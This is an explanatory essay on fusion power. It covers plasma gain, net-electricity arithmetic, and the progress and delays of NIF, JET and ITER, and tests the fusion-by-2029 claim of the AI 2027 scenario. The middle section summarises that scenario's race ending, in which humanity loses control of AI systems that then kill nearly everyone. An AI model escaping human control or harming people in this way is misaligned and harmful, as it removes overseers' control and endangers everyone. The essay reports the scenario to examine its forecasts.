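# Fusion power in superintelligence scenarios and in actual fusion programmes

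## What a fusion machine must achieve before it supplies electricity

Fusion power is electricity generated from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones. The Sun shines by fusion, and hydrogen bombs release fusion energy in a single uncontrolled burst. Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that supplies a power grid, though physicists have worked towards one since the 1950s, at first in government laboratories and more recently also in a growing number of private companies.

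Fusion power also appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some of these are dated stories in which AI systems become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In some of the stories, fusion power arrives within a year or two of superintelligence. Judging such a date is easier if we know what a fusion machine has to do before anyone can buy electricity from it, and how much of this people have already achieved.

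### The reaction and its conditions

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires a very high temperature. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse most easily, and most projects plan to burn this deuterium-tritium (D-T) mix, though the company Helion plans to use deuterium and helium-3. One D-T reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), of which 3.5 MeV goes to a helium nucleus and 14.1 MeV to a neutron (Wurzel and Hsu 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion*).

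The helium nucleus produced by a D-T reaction has a charge, so a magnetic field can hold it while it passes its energy to the surrounding fuel. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight out with 80 per cent of the reaction's energy. A D-T power plant therefore has to stop fast neutrons in a thick layer of material, collect the heat and use it to run a turbine. The same neutrons slowly damage the structure they pass through.

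At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. Plasmas lose some of their energy as X-rays. Both this loss and the heating from fusion rise with the square of the density, so density does not affect which is larger. Below about 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or 50 million degrees Celsius, an idealised D-T plasma radiates more energy than it gains from the helium nuclei that fusion produces.

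Above that temperature, the question is whether the plasma keeps its heat long enough. Physicists measure this with the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to leak away its own heat content. In steady running, the heating from outside plus the heating from helium nuclei must equal radiation plus leakage. Write n for density, T for temperature, τ for confinement time and Q for plasma gain (fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma), and the balance becomes

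n T τ = 3T² / [ (0.2 + 1/Q) · R · E/4 − C√T ]

Here R is the rate at which nuclei react at temperature T, E is 17.6 MeV, 0.2 is the helium nucleus's share of it, and C√T stands for the radiation. The left-hand side is the triple product. Since the right-hand side contains only temperature and gain, each gain has a temperature at which the required triple product is smallest. For D-T fuel that temperature is about 14 keV (some 160 million degrees), where Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a gain of 1 requires 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. Ignition, the point at which the plasma can stay hot without outside heating, requires 2.9 × 10²¹, about six times as much. Uneven density and impurities raise both requirements in a real machine.

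Higher density can make up for shorter confinement, and vice versa. The two main research routes are at opposite extremes. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a 2021 run it held about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre with a confinement time of 0.23 seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a large laser in California, compresses its fuel to roughly 200 billion times that density, and the fuel stays together for less than a tenth of a billionth of a second.

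A higher triple product does not always mean a higher gain, because temperature cannot be traded against density and confinement time in the way those two can be traded against each other. According to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), the American tokamak TFTR holds the tokamak record for triple product because its ion temperatures exceeded 40 keV. Its gain in the record shot was 0.16, whereas JET reached 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product.

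Physicists have also been slow to learn how to predict confinement. In 1982 they found that a tokamak plasma with enough heating jumps into a calmer state that holds heat better. Forty-four years later, in November 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reported a model from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne that predicts how much heating the jump requires.

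### Following the heat to the grid

Plasma gain compares the fusion power a plasma releases with the external heating power delivered to it. A customer cares about net electricity, the amount left for sale after the plant has powered its own heating, magnets, cooling and pumps. A plant can have a high plasma gain and still produce little or no net electricity, and a worked example shows why.

A generic magnetic fusion machine that makes 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating has a plasma gain of 10, which is also the target for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. Neutrons carry away 400 MW of the fusion power. Helium nuclei leave the other 100 MW in the plasma, but in steady running that energy and the 50 MW of heating also escape to the walls and exhaust. The coolant therefore collects 550 MW in total.

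Wurzel and Hsu assume that a turbine turns 40 per cent of this into electricity, which is typical of an ordinary steam cycle. Their figure already includes a small gain from the lithium around the plasma, which gives off heat as it captures neutrons. The generator therefore delivers 220 MW.

The plant uses some of this electricity itself. The same paper gives about 70 per cent as the typical efficiency of the beams and radio waves that heat a magnetically confined plasma, so 50 MW of heating draws 71 MW and leaves 149 MW. The plant must also refrigerate its superconducting magnets to near absolute zero and pump coolant through the whole structure. Those loads vary a lot with the design. If refrigeration takes 30 MW and pumping 40 MW, which are round illustrative figures, the plant sells 79 MW, about 16 per cent of its fusion power. If both loads were twice as large, it would have 9 MW left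 to sell, before accounting for the tritium-handling plant, the control systems and the hours when the machine is idle.

The same arithmetic for other gains, always with 500 MW of fusion power, looks like this (all figures in MW):

| | Q = 5 | Q = 10 | Q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating put into the plasma | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Heat collected | 600 | 550 | 525 |
| Electricity at the generator | 240 | 220 | 210 |
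| Used by the heating systems | 143 | 71 | 36 |
| Refrigeration (assumed) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pumps (assumed) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Net electricity | 27 | 79 | 104 |

Under these assumptions, a plant breaks even on electricity at a gain of about 4. Raising the gain from 5 to 10 increases net electricity more than raising it from 10 to 20, because once the gain reaches 10, the turbine and the fixed loads account for most of the loss.

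As a rule of thumb, Wurzel and Hsu suggest that a practical plant's gain multiplied by its heating efficiency should exceed 10. That implies a gain of roughly 20 for magnetic machines and roughly 100 for laser machines, whose drivers they expect to be about 10 per cent efficient. These thresholds apply to plants that generate electricity with steam turbines. A machine that recovered 95 per cent of all its energy directly as electricity and fed it back at 90 per cent efficiency could in principle sell power at a gain of only 0.5. A D-T machine cannot get near that, because most of its energy leaves as neutrons and becomes heat.

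### The milestones, and who has reached them

Fusion must reach six milestones to get from a working plasma to an industry: plasma gain above 1, long or rapidly repeated operation, net electricity, tritium self-sufficiency, high availability, and repeat construction. The order could vary a little, since a first plant could sell electricity while running on bought tritium, though a fleet could not.

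Only a laser machine has passed a gain of 1. NIF, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal enclosure, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of D-T fuel smaller than a pea. For laser machines, the equivalent of plasma gain is target gain, the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. On 5 December 2022, the capsule released 3.15 megajoules (MJ) after the lasers had delivered 2.05 MJ (Osolin, 2024). NIF set the record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser light produced 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). It was still the record in a November 2026 news report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

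NIF opened in 2009, and in 2013 its gain was 0.01. Wurzel and Hsu list gains of 0.09 in February 2021, 0.69 that August, 1.51 in December 2022 and 4.13 in 2025. Extrapolating from the first decade would have badly underestimated the next four years, which optimists about faster research can fairly cite, though sceptics can reply that NIF took thirteen years to reach a gain above 1. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, that fusion machines generally take 10 to 15 years from start-up to reach near-peak performance, and he thought this was unlikely to change soon.

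Magnetic machines remain below 1. JET reached 0.63 in 1997, producing 16 MW of fusion power from 26 MW of heating. Since then, a lack of suitable machines has held back progress more than the physics has. EUROfusion's *JET's final fusion campaigns set a new energy record* names JET and the long-closed TFTR as the only tokamaks that could run on D-T fuel, and JET shut down in December 2023. ITER and the smaller American tokamak SPARC are the main attempts to go past 1.

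JET has the better result for long operation, although its record pulse lasted only six seconds and a power plant has to run for months. EUROfusion's *Breaking New Ground* describes the pulse, which released 69.26 MJ from 0.21 milligrams of fuel in October 2023, during JET's final D-T campaign. That beat JET's earlier records of 59 MJ and 22.7 MJ. EUROfusion added that the pulse released 20 times the energy of a NIF shot from the same month. This comparison is correct for total energy, but the JET pulse had a gain of 0.37, so the plasma absorbed about 190 MJ of heating to release 69 MJ, or about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat.

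A laser plant would have to fire repeatedly instead. In their 2025 paper, Wurzel and Hsu count eight NIF shots above a gain of 1 between December 2022 and May 2025, and the laboratory has reported several more since. Becker says a typical 500 MW power station would need around one shot a second. At that rate, the record yield would supply 8.6 MW of heat, but generating 500 MW of electricity with a 40 per cent efficient turbine takes 1,250 MW, so each shot would have to release about 145 times the record. Reliability is also a problem. Tammy Ma, one of NIF's lead scientists, told Becker that "we don't get ignition every time", and she disagrees with people who call the science solved.

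Fusion had not yet produced net electricity when Becker wrote in May 2025. The plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told him that in 75 years of research nobody had produced any electric power from fusion. Tritium self-sufficiency requires a breeding blanket, a lithium-bearing layer that captures neutrons, makes new tritium and collects heat. Nobody had built one at full scale. High availability means running most of the year without long stops to replace damaged parts, and a machine that has run for seconds offers almost no evidence about that. Repeat construction means building the tenth plant faster and more cheaply than the first, so it cannot begin until there is a first plant worth copying.

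### Reading a gain announcement

News reports regularly present the first milestone as if it were the third. In December 2022 TRT World's *US scientists announce fusion milestone raising hopes for clean power* described a reaction that had "generated more energy than it took to produce", although the article reported further down that the lasers had needed 300 MJ from the grid. After the 2025 record, Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* called NIF the only fusion experiment that gives back more energy than it takes in, although NIF gives back only a few per cent of the energy it draws from the grid.

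The confusion is understandable, because the same shot has several correct gains, depending on which energy input is counted. Hurricane (2024), a physicist at Livermore, gives the typical energy budget as 300 to 400 MJ in the capacitor banks, 1 to 1.9 MJ of laser light on the target, 150 to 250 kJ of X-rays on the capsule, and 10 to 20 kJ in the fuel itself. The 3.15 MJ produced in December 2022 was therefore a gain of 150 to 300 relative to the energy in the fuel, 13 to 21 relative to the X-rays, 1.5 relative to the laser light, and about 0.01 relative to the capacitor banks. If the April 2025 shot drew a similar amount of electricity, it returned 2 to 3 per cent of it, as heat. The word "ignition" is also ambiguous. In another set of slides, Hurricane warns that people often conflate it with gain, and the US Department of Energy adopted a definition under which any target gain above 1 counts.

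The 300 MJ also reflects the design of the laser rather than a law of nature. At the 2022 announcement, according to Rev's transcript (2022), one of the speakers said that the designers had built the laser for maximum energy, not efficiency. Other drivers waste much less. In July 2026 the company Pacific Fusion announced, as reported by POWER, that a prototype driver, which is meant to compress fuel with electrical pulses, had fired more than 3,000 times at 95 per cent efficiency. Each pulse carried only around 6 kilojoules and went into a resistor, not fuel, so the result is evidence about the driver's efficiency but not about the gain of any target.

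A reader of any fusion announcement can ask where the "energy in" was measured, whether the "energy out" was heat or electricity, and how long the machine sustained the result or how often it was repeated. An announcement that gives energy figures only at the first boundary, the plasma or the target, is about the first milestone.

### What sets the pace

Some of the remaining milestones in fusion research mainly require more thought, but scenarios that put a superintelligence in charge in effect assume that most of them do. The bottlenecks fall into three kinds, and recent work at NIF provides good examples of two.

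A cognitive bottleneck is a delay that better design, prediction or planning would shorten. NIF's capsules are carbon shells with a little tungsten mixed in to keep hard X-rays from heating the fuel too early. The tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges, which simulations suggested helped shell material mix into the fuel and cool it, so designers tapered the tungsten gradually instead. According to the report on iXBT, the neutron yield rose by as much as 2.2 times over the nearest comparable shot with the old capsule, with no more laser energy. Greater intelligence could readily produce gains of this kind. But the same improved design gave 5 MJ in February 2025 and 8.6 MJ in April, a difference the laboratory attributes to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

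Fabrication bottlenecks are limits on how fast people or machines can make parts, materials and buildings. In early 2026 NIF was running below full power because debris had been damaging the optics at the end of its beamlines. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), written by the facility's director, reported that staff understood the damage and had demonstrated solutions. They still had to remove, refurbish and reinstall 192 one-ton optical modules, starting with the 32 worst, and Brunton expected this to last until the 2031 fiscal year if the money came. He blamed late funding for part of the trouble, so the schedule reflects more than how fast such work can go. Even so, years of work remained after staff had largely worked out what to do. A robot economy, in which robots directed by AI do most of the work in factories and mines, would address this sort of delay.

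A physical-time bottleneck is a delay set by the speed of a physical process. Neutron damage is the clearest example in fusion. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in the steel and other materials around the plasma, which can become porous and lose strength over time. To show that a wall will last for years in a power plant, engineers have to expose samples to a comparable dose of neutrons, and Becker reported in 2025 that no facility could do this for fusion. Better theory could help engineers choose more promising alloys and test fewer that fail. A stronger neutron source would deliver the dose sooner, but it has to be built first, and the damage would still take time to accumulate.

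## What the scenario endings claim about fusion

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that puts fusion power soon after superintelligence. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In late 2027 a committee that oversees the company has to decide whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee presses on, and humanity loses control and is then wiped out. In the slowdown ending, the company rebuilds its AI in a form that people can monitor, and a small group of humans stays in charge.

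### Fusion in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an AI called Safer-3 by February 2028 that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with its successor, Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the best humans in every domain. In 2029, robots, fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases become commonplace. Flying cars appear, and cities become clean and safe.

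The ending contains nothing else about fusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not specify a type of machine, a builder, a number of plants or an amount of electricity. But "commonplace" implies more than a single demonstration plant.

The plainer reading of the passage on 2029 is that fusion power is widespread by the end of that year. A more generous reading is that fusion starts to spread in 2029 and keeps spreading afterwards, since the passage comes just after a remark that the world changes dramatically over the next few years. On the plainer reading, the lag between superintelligence and widespread fusion power is 8 to 20 months, counting from the end of April 2028 to the start and end of 2029.

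### Solar panels in the race ending

Solar panels are the only energy technology named in the race ending. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where the usual permits and rules do not apply and an AI plans factory construction. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled these zones, a second round of zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then expands into land where people live, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone.

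Kokotajlo and colleagues also favour solar power over fusion in an appendix on how fast a robot economy could double. They imagine companies converting existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials and energy. By then, they write, the new factories will have produced huge quantities of mining robots and solar panels. They mention fusion only in a footnote: "Possibly also more advanced sources of energy, such as fusion power."

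The slowdown ending lists fusion among the things ordinary people notice, along with medicines and flying cars. When the authors discuss what would power a fast-growing industrial economy, they name solar panels and treat fusion as a possible extra. They do not claim that a robot economy would run on fusion, though a reader who merges the two endings could get that impression.

The claim about fusion appears in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which its authors thought less likely than the race ending. They wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the slowdown ending later, as their best guess at how humans could stay in control from the same starting point, and they stress that they do not recommend it as a plan. The two endings do not contradict each other on energy, since an economy could have both sources, but someone who cites *AI 2027* as a forecast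 of fusion in 2029 is relying on half a sentence in the slowdown ending.

AI 2027 describes much of its scenario as guesswork and says its forecasts are much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. It says that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than described, and it compares forecasting later events to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It presents no model of fusion development to support the 2029 date.

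### The reasoning behind the speed

The scenario contains a general argument for why technology advances so fast after superintelligence, which should be stated fairly before it is applied to fusion.

The argument starts with how much research the AIs can do. In April 2028 almost a million superhuman AI researchers work around the clock at 40 times human speed. By numbers and speed alone they match about 40 million people, and each is better than the best human scientists. By May, AIs in both countries have made decades of design progress. If the main obstacle to fusion were finding the right magnet layout or the right way to stabilise a plasma, these AIs might overcome it within months.

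AI 2027 notes that the United States makes about a million cars a month, and estimates that buying and converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment. In the race ending, production reaches that rate at the end of 2028. The AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each piece of equipment.

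The authors concede that no country has converted its factories this quickly. They assume about five times the pace at which car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. They also cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They say they discount this example heavily and would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

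Permits would normally slow such a programme, but the special economic zones remove them. The authors estimate that a self-sufficient robot economy inside the zones would double in about a year, and that trade with the human economy would shorten this. Their main evidence is a rough calculation about Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, while the building probably weighs well under a million tons. If a car factory can make its own weight in cars within a year, they argue, perhaps an economy of robots and factories could copy itself in a year too.

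On these assumptions, a million robots a month from July 2028 would add up to 18 million by the end of 2029, well over twice the number of people who work in American construction. Many of these machines would be fixed factory equipment, and in the story the Pentagon gets first claim on the rest, but a labour shortage would probably not be the obstacle to building a fusion plant.

The doubling time helps much less than it seems to. An economy that doubles every year grows only about 3.2-fold in 20 months. That growth multiplies what already exists, and no factory today makes fusion power plants. Within those 20 months, nearly all the fusion equipment would have to come from factories that now make something else, or from new ones that robots built for the purpose.

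The Shanghai comparison also has a gap, because a car factory does not produce the presses, robots, chips and buildings that another car factory would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the figure as a reference point rather than a derivation, and say that all of this is hard to predict.

*AI 2027* says of robots that "The bottleneck is physical", because equipment has to be bought and assembled, and machines have to be made and moved. Most of its argument explains why superintelligent management would shorten this fabrication bottleneck. It says much less about physical-time bottlenecks, although it recognises them in other fields. In the race ending, new medicines pass through the American drug regulator at record speed, which is still "excruciatingly slow", and the AIs designing robots still need some real-world experiments, though fewer than human engineers would. It describes no similar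 delay for fusion. A critic can reasonably object that the list for 2029 puts a power source whose walls must survive years of neutron damage beside products that engineers could test in weeks.

By February 2028 in the scenario, Safer-3 speeds up AI research about 200-fold. Kokotajlo and colleagues define this multiplier as covering everything, including the time that experiments take, but they define it for AI algorithms, where an experiment is a computation. Their definition does not support dividing the remaining decades of fusion research by 200 to get an early date, and they do not do this. They also warn that research with a high multiplier reaches hard limits sooner. If ordinary research on a problem would stall after 5 to 10 years, research at 100 times the speed would stall after 18 to 37 days.

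### Energy in other accounts of an automated economy

The AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, and described it in the announcement as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting it arrive in 2030.

World GDP in Plan A still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quoted beneath the announcement. That averages about 70 per cent a year, or a doubling every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles each year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

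Neither the announcement nor *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's long summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, names an energy source for this growth. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote a smaller part of Plan A, lists cured diseases, solved social ills and probably flying cars. The closest he comes to discussing energy demand is describing a payment to every citizen that the government ties to the production of computing power. Adjusted for falling prices, the payment rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. Unless chips became far more efficient, computing growth on that scale would need an enormous amount of new electricity. Fast growth in a scenario is therefore weak evidence that its authors expect fusion.

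Plan A also separates the arrival of AIs that match top human experts from the arrival of superintelligence, which come almost together in *AI 2027*. In the mid-2030s the two governments halt AI progress at about the level of the most gifted humans, then set millions or billions of these AIs to work on nearly every open problem. Superintelligence comes only after that. If these AIs were enough to finish fusion research, fusion plants could open years before superintelligence, and the lag would be negative. The lag for Plan A would therefore have to be counted from when AIs match top human experts. In *AI 2027* this happens in February 2028, so counting from then would lengthen its lag only slightly, to between 10 and 22 months.

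The most detailed work on energy in an automated economy is a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, which is closer to engineering economics than to fiction. The author uses government tables of what each American industry buys from every other to calculate how fast factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves once machines do all the work. The author chooses solar panels for the fast-growing electricity supply at the centre of the analysis and sets fusion aside as speculative and too slow to build.

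The series' estimate of how long the transition would take bears on the scenario's date. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates how quickly today's economy could turn into one that grows as fast as possible while people's consumption holds steady. Energy production, the slowest to expand of the sectors that matter for growth, could double within roughly four years of full automation, but not within two, even if the economy reinvests everything it can spare. The delay arises because the industries that make machinery and other capital goods are only a small part of American production, and they have to grow before anything else can.

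This finding does not refute *AI 2027*, because fusion could supply a tenth of today's electricity without total energy production doubling. The author also assumes present-day methods of production, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues assume decades of design progress. But the calculation counts from full automation, which the slowdown ending has not reached in April 2028, since in May there are still too few robots to take everybody's job. If solar farms and gas plants, which companies already know how to build, need two to four years after full automation to double energy production, a technology without a supply chain is unlikely to be faster.

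One good reason for such an economy to want fusion is that it would need much less land than solar power. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (TW) today. If energy use grew in step with the 200-fold growth of Plan A, it would reach 4,000 TW. Sunlight reaches the world's land at an average rate of about 27,000 TW, and panels covering all of that land would yield some 5,500 TW if they turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity.

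Fusion would also make waste heat a bigger problem. Four thousand terawatts of extra heat, spread over the whole planet, comes to about 8 watts per square metre, roughly twice the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Fusion would add this heat to what the Earth already receives, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have become heat anyway. The land argument applies to the 2030s and beyond, but it cannot explain fusion in 2029, because there would still be plenty of desert for solar panels twenty months after superintelligence.

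### Turning the claim into two tests

*AI 2027* puts superintelligence in April 2028 in its slowdown ending, while Plan A, a later work by the same authors, puts it in 2030 without government action. A date such as "fusion by 2029" is therefore a poor test, since it could fail just because AI progress was slower than expected. The lag between superintelligence and fusion can still be tested if superintelligence arrives later. If it arrived during 2030 and the lag stayed at 8 to 20 months, fusion power would become commonplace between September 2030 and August 2032.

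"Commonplace" still needs a definition that someone could check. Two tests, one lenient and one demanding, cover most of what the word could mean.

A scenario passes the one-plant test if a single fusion plant has sold electricity to a grid for a year. The plant may stop for repairs, but over the year it must sell more electricity than it buys. This rules out a machine that powers the grid for a few seconds and draws from it for the rest of the day. The pass is dated to the first day of that year, so that the test itself does not add twelve months to the scenario's date. A subsidised plant would pass, and so would one that runs on bought tritium. A pass would show that fusion can supply electricity, but fusion power could still be far from "commonplace".

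The fleet test asks whether fusion plants supply 1 per cent of American electricity, or, in a stricter version, 10 per cent, measured over a month. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a round figure for the mid-2020s. A plant that delivers 400 MW and runs 90 per cent of the time produces

400 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 3.15 TWh a year.

One per cent of American generation is 44 TWh, the output of 14 such plants. Ten per cent is 440 TWh, the output of 140. The plant counts depend on the plants' size and reliability. The 79 MW plant in the table below is the worked example from earlier.

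| Net electricity per plant | Share of the year running | Output per plant (TWh a year) | Plants for 1% | Plants for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 90% | 3.15 | 14 | 140 |
| 400 MW | 50% | 1.75 | 25 | 251 |
| 79 MW | 90% | 0.62 | 71 | 706 |

Running 90 per cent of the time is a generous assumption for a new technology. American fission plants achieve about that after decades of practice, and the first fusion plants will probably stop more often while their operators learn which parts fail. If early plants run 50 per cent of the time, which might be more realistic, the fleet has to be almost twice as large.

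The United States has a little over 90 commercial fission reactors, most of them much larger than 400 MW, and they supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. Meeting the 10 per cent threshold would take 140 fusion plants, more than the number of American fission reactors. If all 140 opened during 2029, one would start up about every two and a half days. If the 14 plants needed for 1 per cent opened that year, one would start up about every 26 days, beginning on 1 January, when Safer-4 would be eight months old.

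The fleet test is based on America's current electricity generation, which favours the scenario. If the robot economy doubled every year and its electricity use kept pace, 1 per cent of generation at the end of 2029 would be much more than 44 TWh. A fixed target also means that nobody has to forecast how much electricity a superintelligent economy would use.

People will also disagree about when to start counting. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives at a clear moment, but real AI systems may be far better than people at some work and worse at other work for years, and companies have commercial reasons to announce the threshold early. The fairest rule is to start counting when a system meets the scenario's description of Safer-4, which is vastly better than the best humans in every domain. A looser definition would start the count sooner and make the scenario's lag harder to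 match.

The shifting dates for superintelligence create a further problem, especially for the one-plant test. People are already building fusion machines, so each year that superintelligence is delayed gives these projects another year of ordinary progress, and the gap between superintelligence and the first working plant could shrink without any help from AI. If superintelligence arrived in 2032 and a plant already under construction began selling power in 2033, the lag would fall within the scenario's range, but the engineers who started the plant in the 2020s would deserve most of the credit. To judge how much superintelligence had sped things up, we would need to know when the plant would have opened without it.

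## Checking the tokamak projects: ITER, SPARC and BEST

The schedules of existing projects are the best available guide to when a fusion plant would open without superintelligence. The three most important tokamaks under construction are ITER in the south of France, SPARC in Massachusetts, and BEST (the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak) in Hefei, eastern China. All three are experiments, but Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company building SPARC, plans to follow it with a power plant called ARC. All future dates below are targets, and both ITER and CFS have missed earlier ones.

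### ITER's schedule

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER together. Their main goal is to hold a plasma gain of at least 10 for 400 seconds at a time, at 500 MW of fusion power. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) also gives a later goal, a gain of 5 in steady operation. The machine has no turbine, so it will never supply electricity.

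ITER's managers replaced their schedule in 2024. The old schedule, from 2016, had already extended construction to 2025 and added $5.2 billion to the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*.

| | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma (a brief test at low current) | December 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research operation | no equivalent | 2034 |
| Deuterium-deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 |
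| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of D-T operation | 2035 | 2039 |

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* is right about the length of the delay in switching the machine on, but the research is delayed by less. Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years and deuterium-tritium operation by four. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have carried 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of ITER's full current, in ordinary hydrogen, and four more stages of assembly would have followed. The machine that starts up in 2034 will already have its shield blocks and its divertor (the part that takes the heat and exhaust from the plasma). ITER therefore told World Nuclear News (*ITER's proposed new timeline*) that the two starting dates are not directly comparable.

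The date ITER starts deuterium-tritium operation matters most for judging a fusion forecast, because ITER cannot reach a gain of 10 before then. If Loarte is right that fusion machines take 10 to 15 years from start-up to near-peak performance, ITER's best results will come between 2044 and 2049.

The new schedule also adds €5 billion to the cost, according to Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general. A year later, Barabaschi (2025) reported that the ITER Council, which represents the members, had signalled overall approval of the schedule. The Council had approved the spending plan only to the end of 2028, and national governments still had to confirm that. The members have therefore not yet agreed on funding for the five years before the 2034 start.

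Assembly has gone well under the new schedule. The vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped steel chamber that will hold the plasma, comes in nine sectors of 440 tonnes each. Workers fit each sector with two magnet coils and a thermal shield, then lower the module, which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into a pit. ITER (2026) announced that workers had installed the sixth module on 28 July 2026, almost six months early, after a 30-hour lift.

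The ninth and last sector of ITER's vacuum vessel reached the site on 2 October 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). ITER now has every part of the machine's core, but not the divertor or the other components that go inside the vessel. Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* reports that the last module should be in the pit by mid-2027 instead of December 2027.

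The early modules have not changed the 2034 date, because so much work follows them. Welders have to join the nine sectors into one ring and fit 93 flexible bellows that let the vessel move by up to 2.5 centimetres as it warms and cools. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) puts the welding project that includes the bellows at five years. It began in the summer of 2026, so it should last until about 2031. After that, workers have to install the remaining internal parts, cool the magnets to near absolute zero, and test every system.

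### Why ITER fell behind

ITER's troubles are the best-documented delays in fusion, so they are a good test of how much more intelligence would help.

Some of the worst delays came from the vacuum vessel. The edges where welders have to join its sectors had the wrong shape, and repairing them took three years, until the contractor handed over the last repaired sector on 2 September 2026. ITER slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) call the vessel the "first example of a major assembly issue". This was mainly a fabrication bottleneck. The five European sectors alone took 16 years to make, with over 2 million hours of labour and 750 kilometres of weld. Better prediction of how welding distorts steel might have prevented some of the errors, but workers still had to grind and rebuild the edges of enormous steel parts.

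The thermal shields, which keep heat away from the superconducting magnets, had a different fault. Inspectors found microscopic cracks in their cooling pipes where chlorine residues had attacked the stressed metal. Between 2023 and July 2026, repair teams removed about 11 kilometres of pipe, ground off a tonne of silver coating, and made and welded new pipes. Engineers have long known that chlorine can crack stainless steel, so a more careful review of the manufacturing process could have prevented the damage. The original error was therefore cognitive, though repairing it took three years of fabrication work. These cracks also take time to form, so a pipe can pass factory inspection and fail later.

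Physics World reported that the French nuclear regulator paused ITER's assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. A regulator's hold fits the three categories less neatly, but it is best counted as cognitive because resolving such a concern mostly takes calculation and redesign. A special economic zone like the one in *AI 2027* would remove the hold, but the builders would still have to show that the shielding worked or risk discovering a flaw after the machine had become radioactive.

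The pandemic slowed the fabrication of ITER's parts by closing suppliers' factories, reducing their workforce, delaying shipping and making inspections harder. A robot economy would be less exposed to a human disease.

ITER also decided to make the inner wall of tungsten instead of beryllium, and says it did so because tungsten is more relevant to future power plants. It presents the change as a feature of the new schedule, not as a cause of the old one's failure. Choosing the material was intellectual work, but the choice affects fabrication and testing. The builders will add heating power and fit a temporary wall to protect the machine during the first research phase. A faster designer could have made the choice sooner, but ITER would still need time to see how the plasma behaves next to tungsten.

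ITER also admits that its planning was too optimistic. In slides for ITER, Becoulet lists "unrealistic plans", a purely cognitive problem, among the reasons for the new schedule.

| Cause of delay | Kind of bottleneck | Could more intelligence have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misshapen vessel edges | Fabrication | Partly, by predicting how welds distort steel |
| Cracked cooling pipes | Cognitive in origin, fabrication in repair | Largely, by checking the manufacturing process |
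| Regulator's hold | Cognitive | Largely, by settling the shielding earlier |
| Pandemic | Fabrication | No, but robots would have kept working |
| Change of wall material | Cognitive, with added fabrication and testing | The choice could have come earlier |
| Optimistic planning | Cognitive | Yes, though this would have corrected the date more than the pace |

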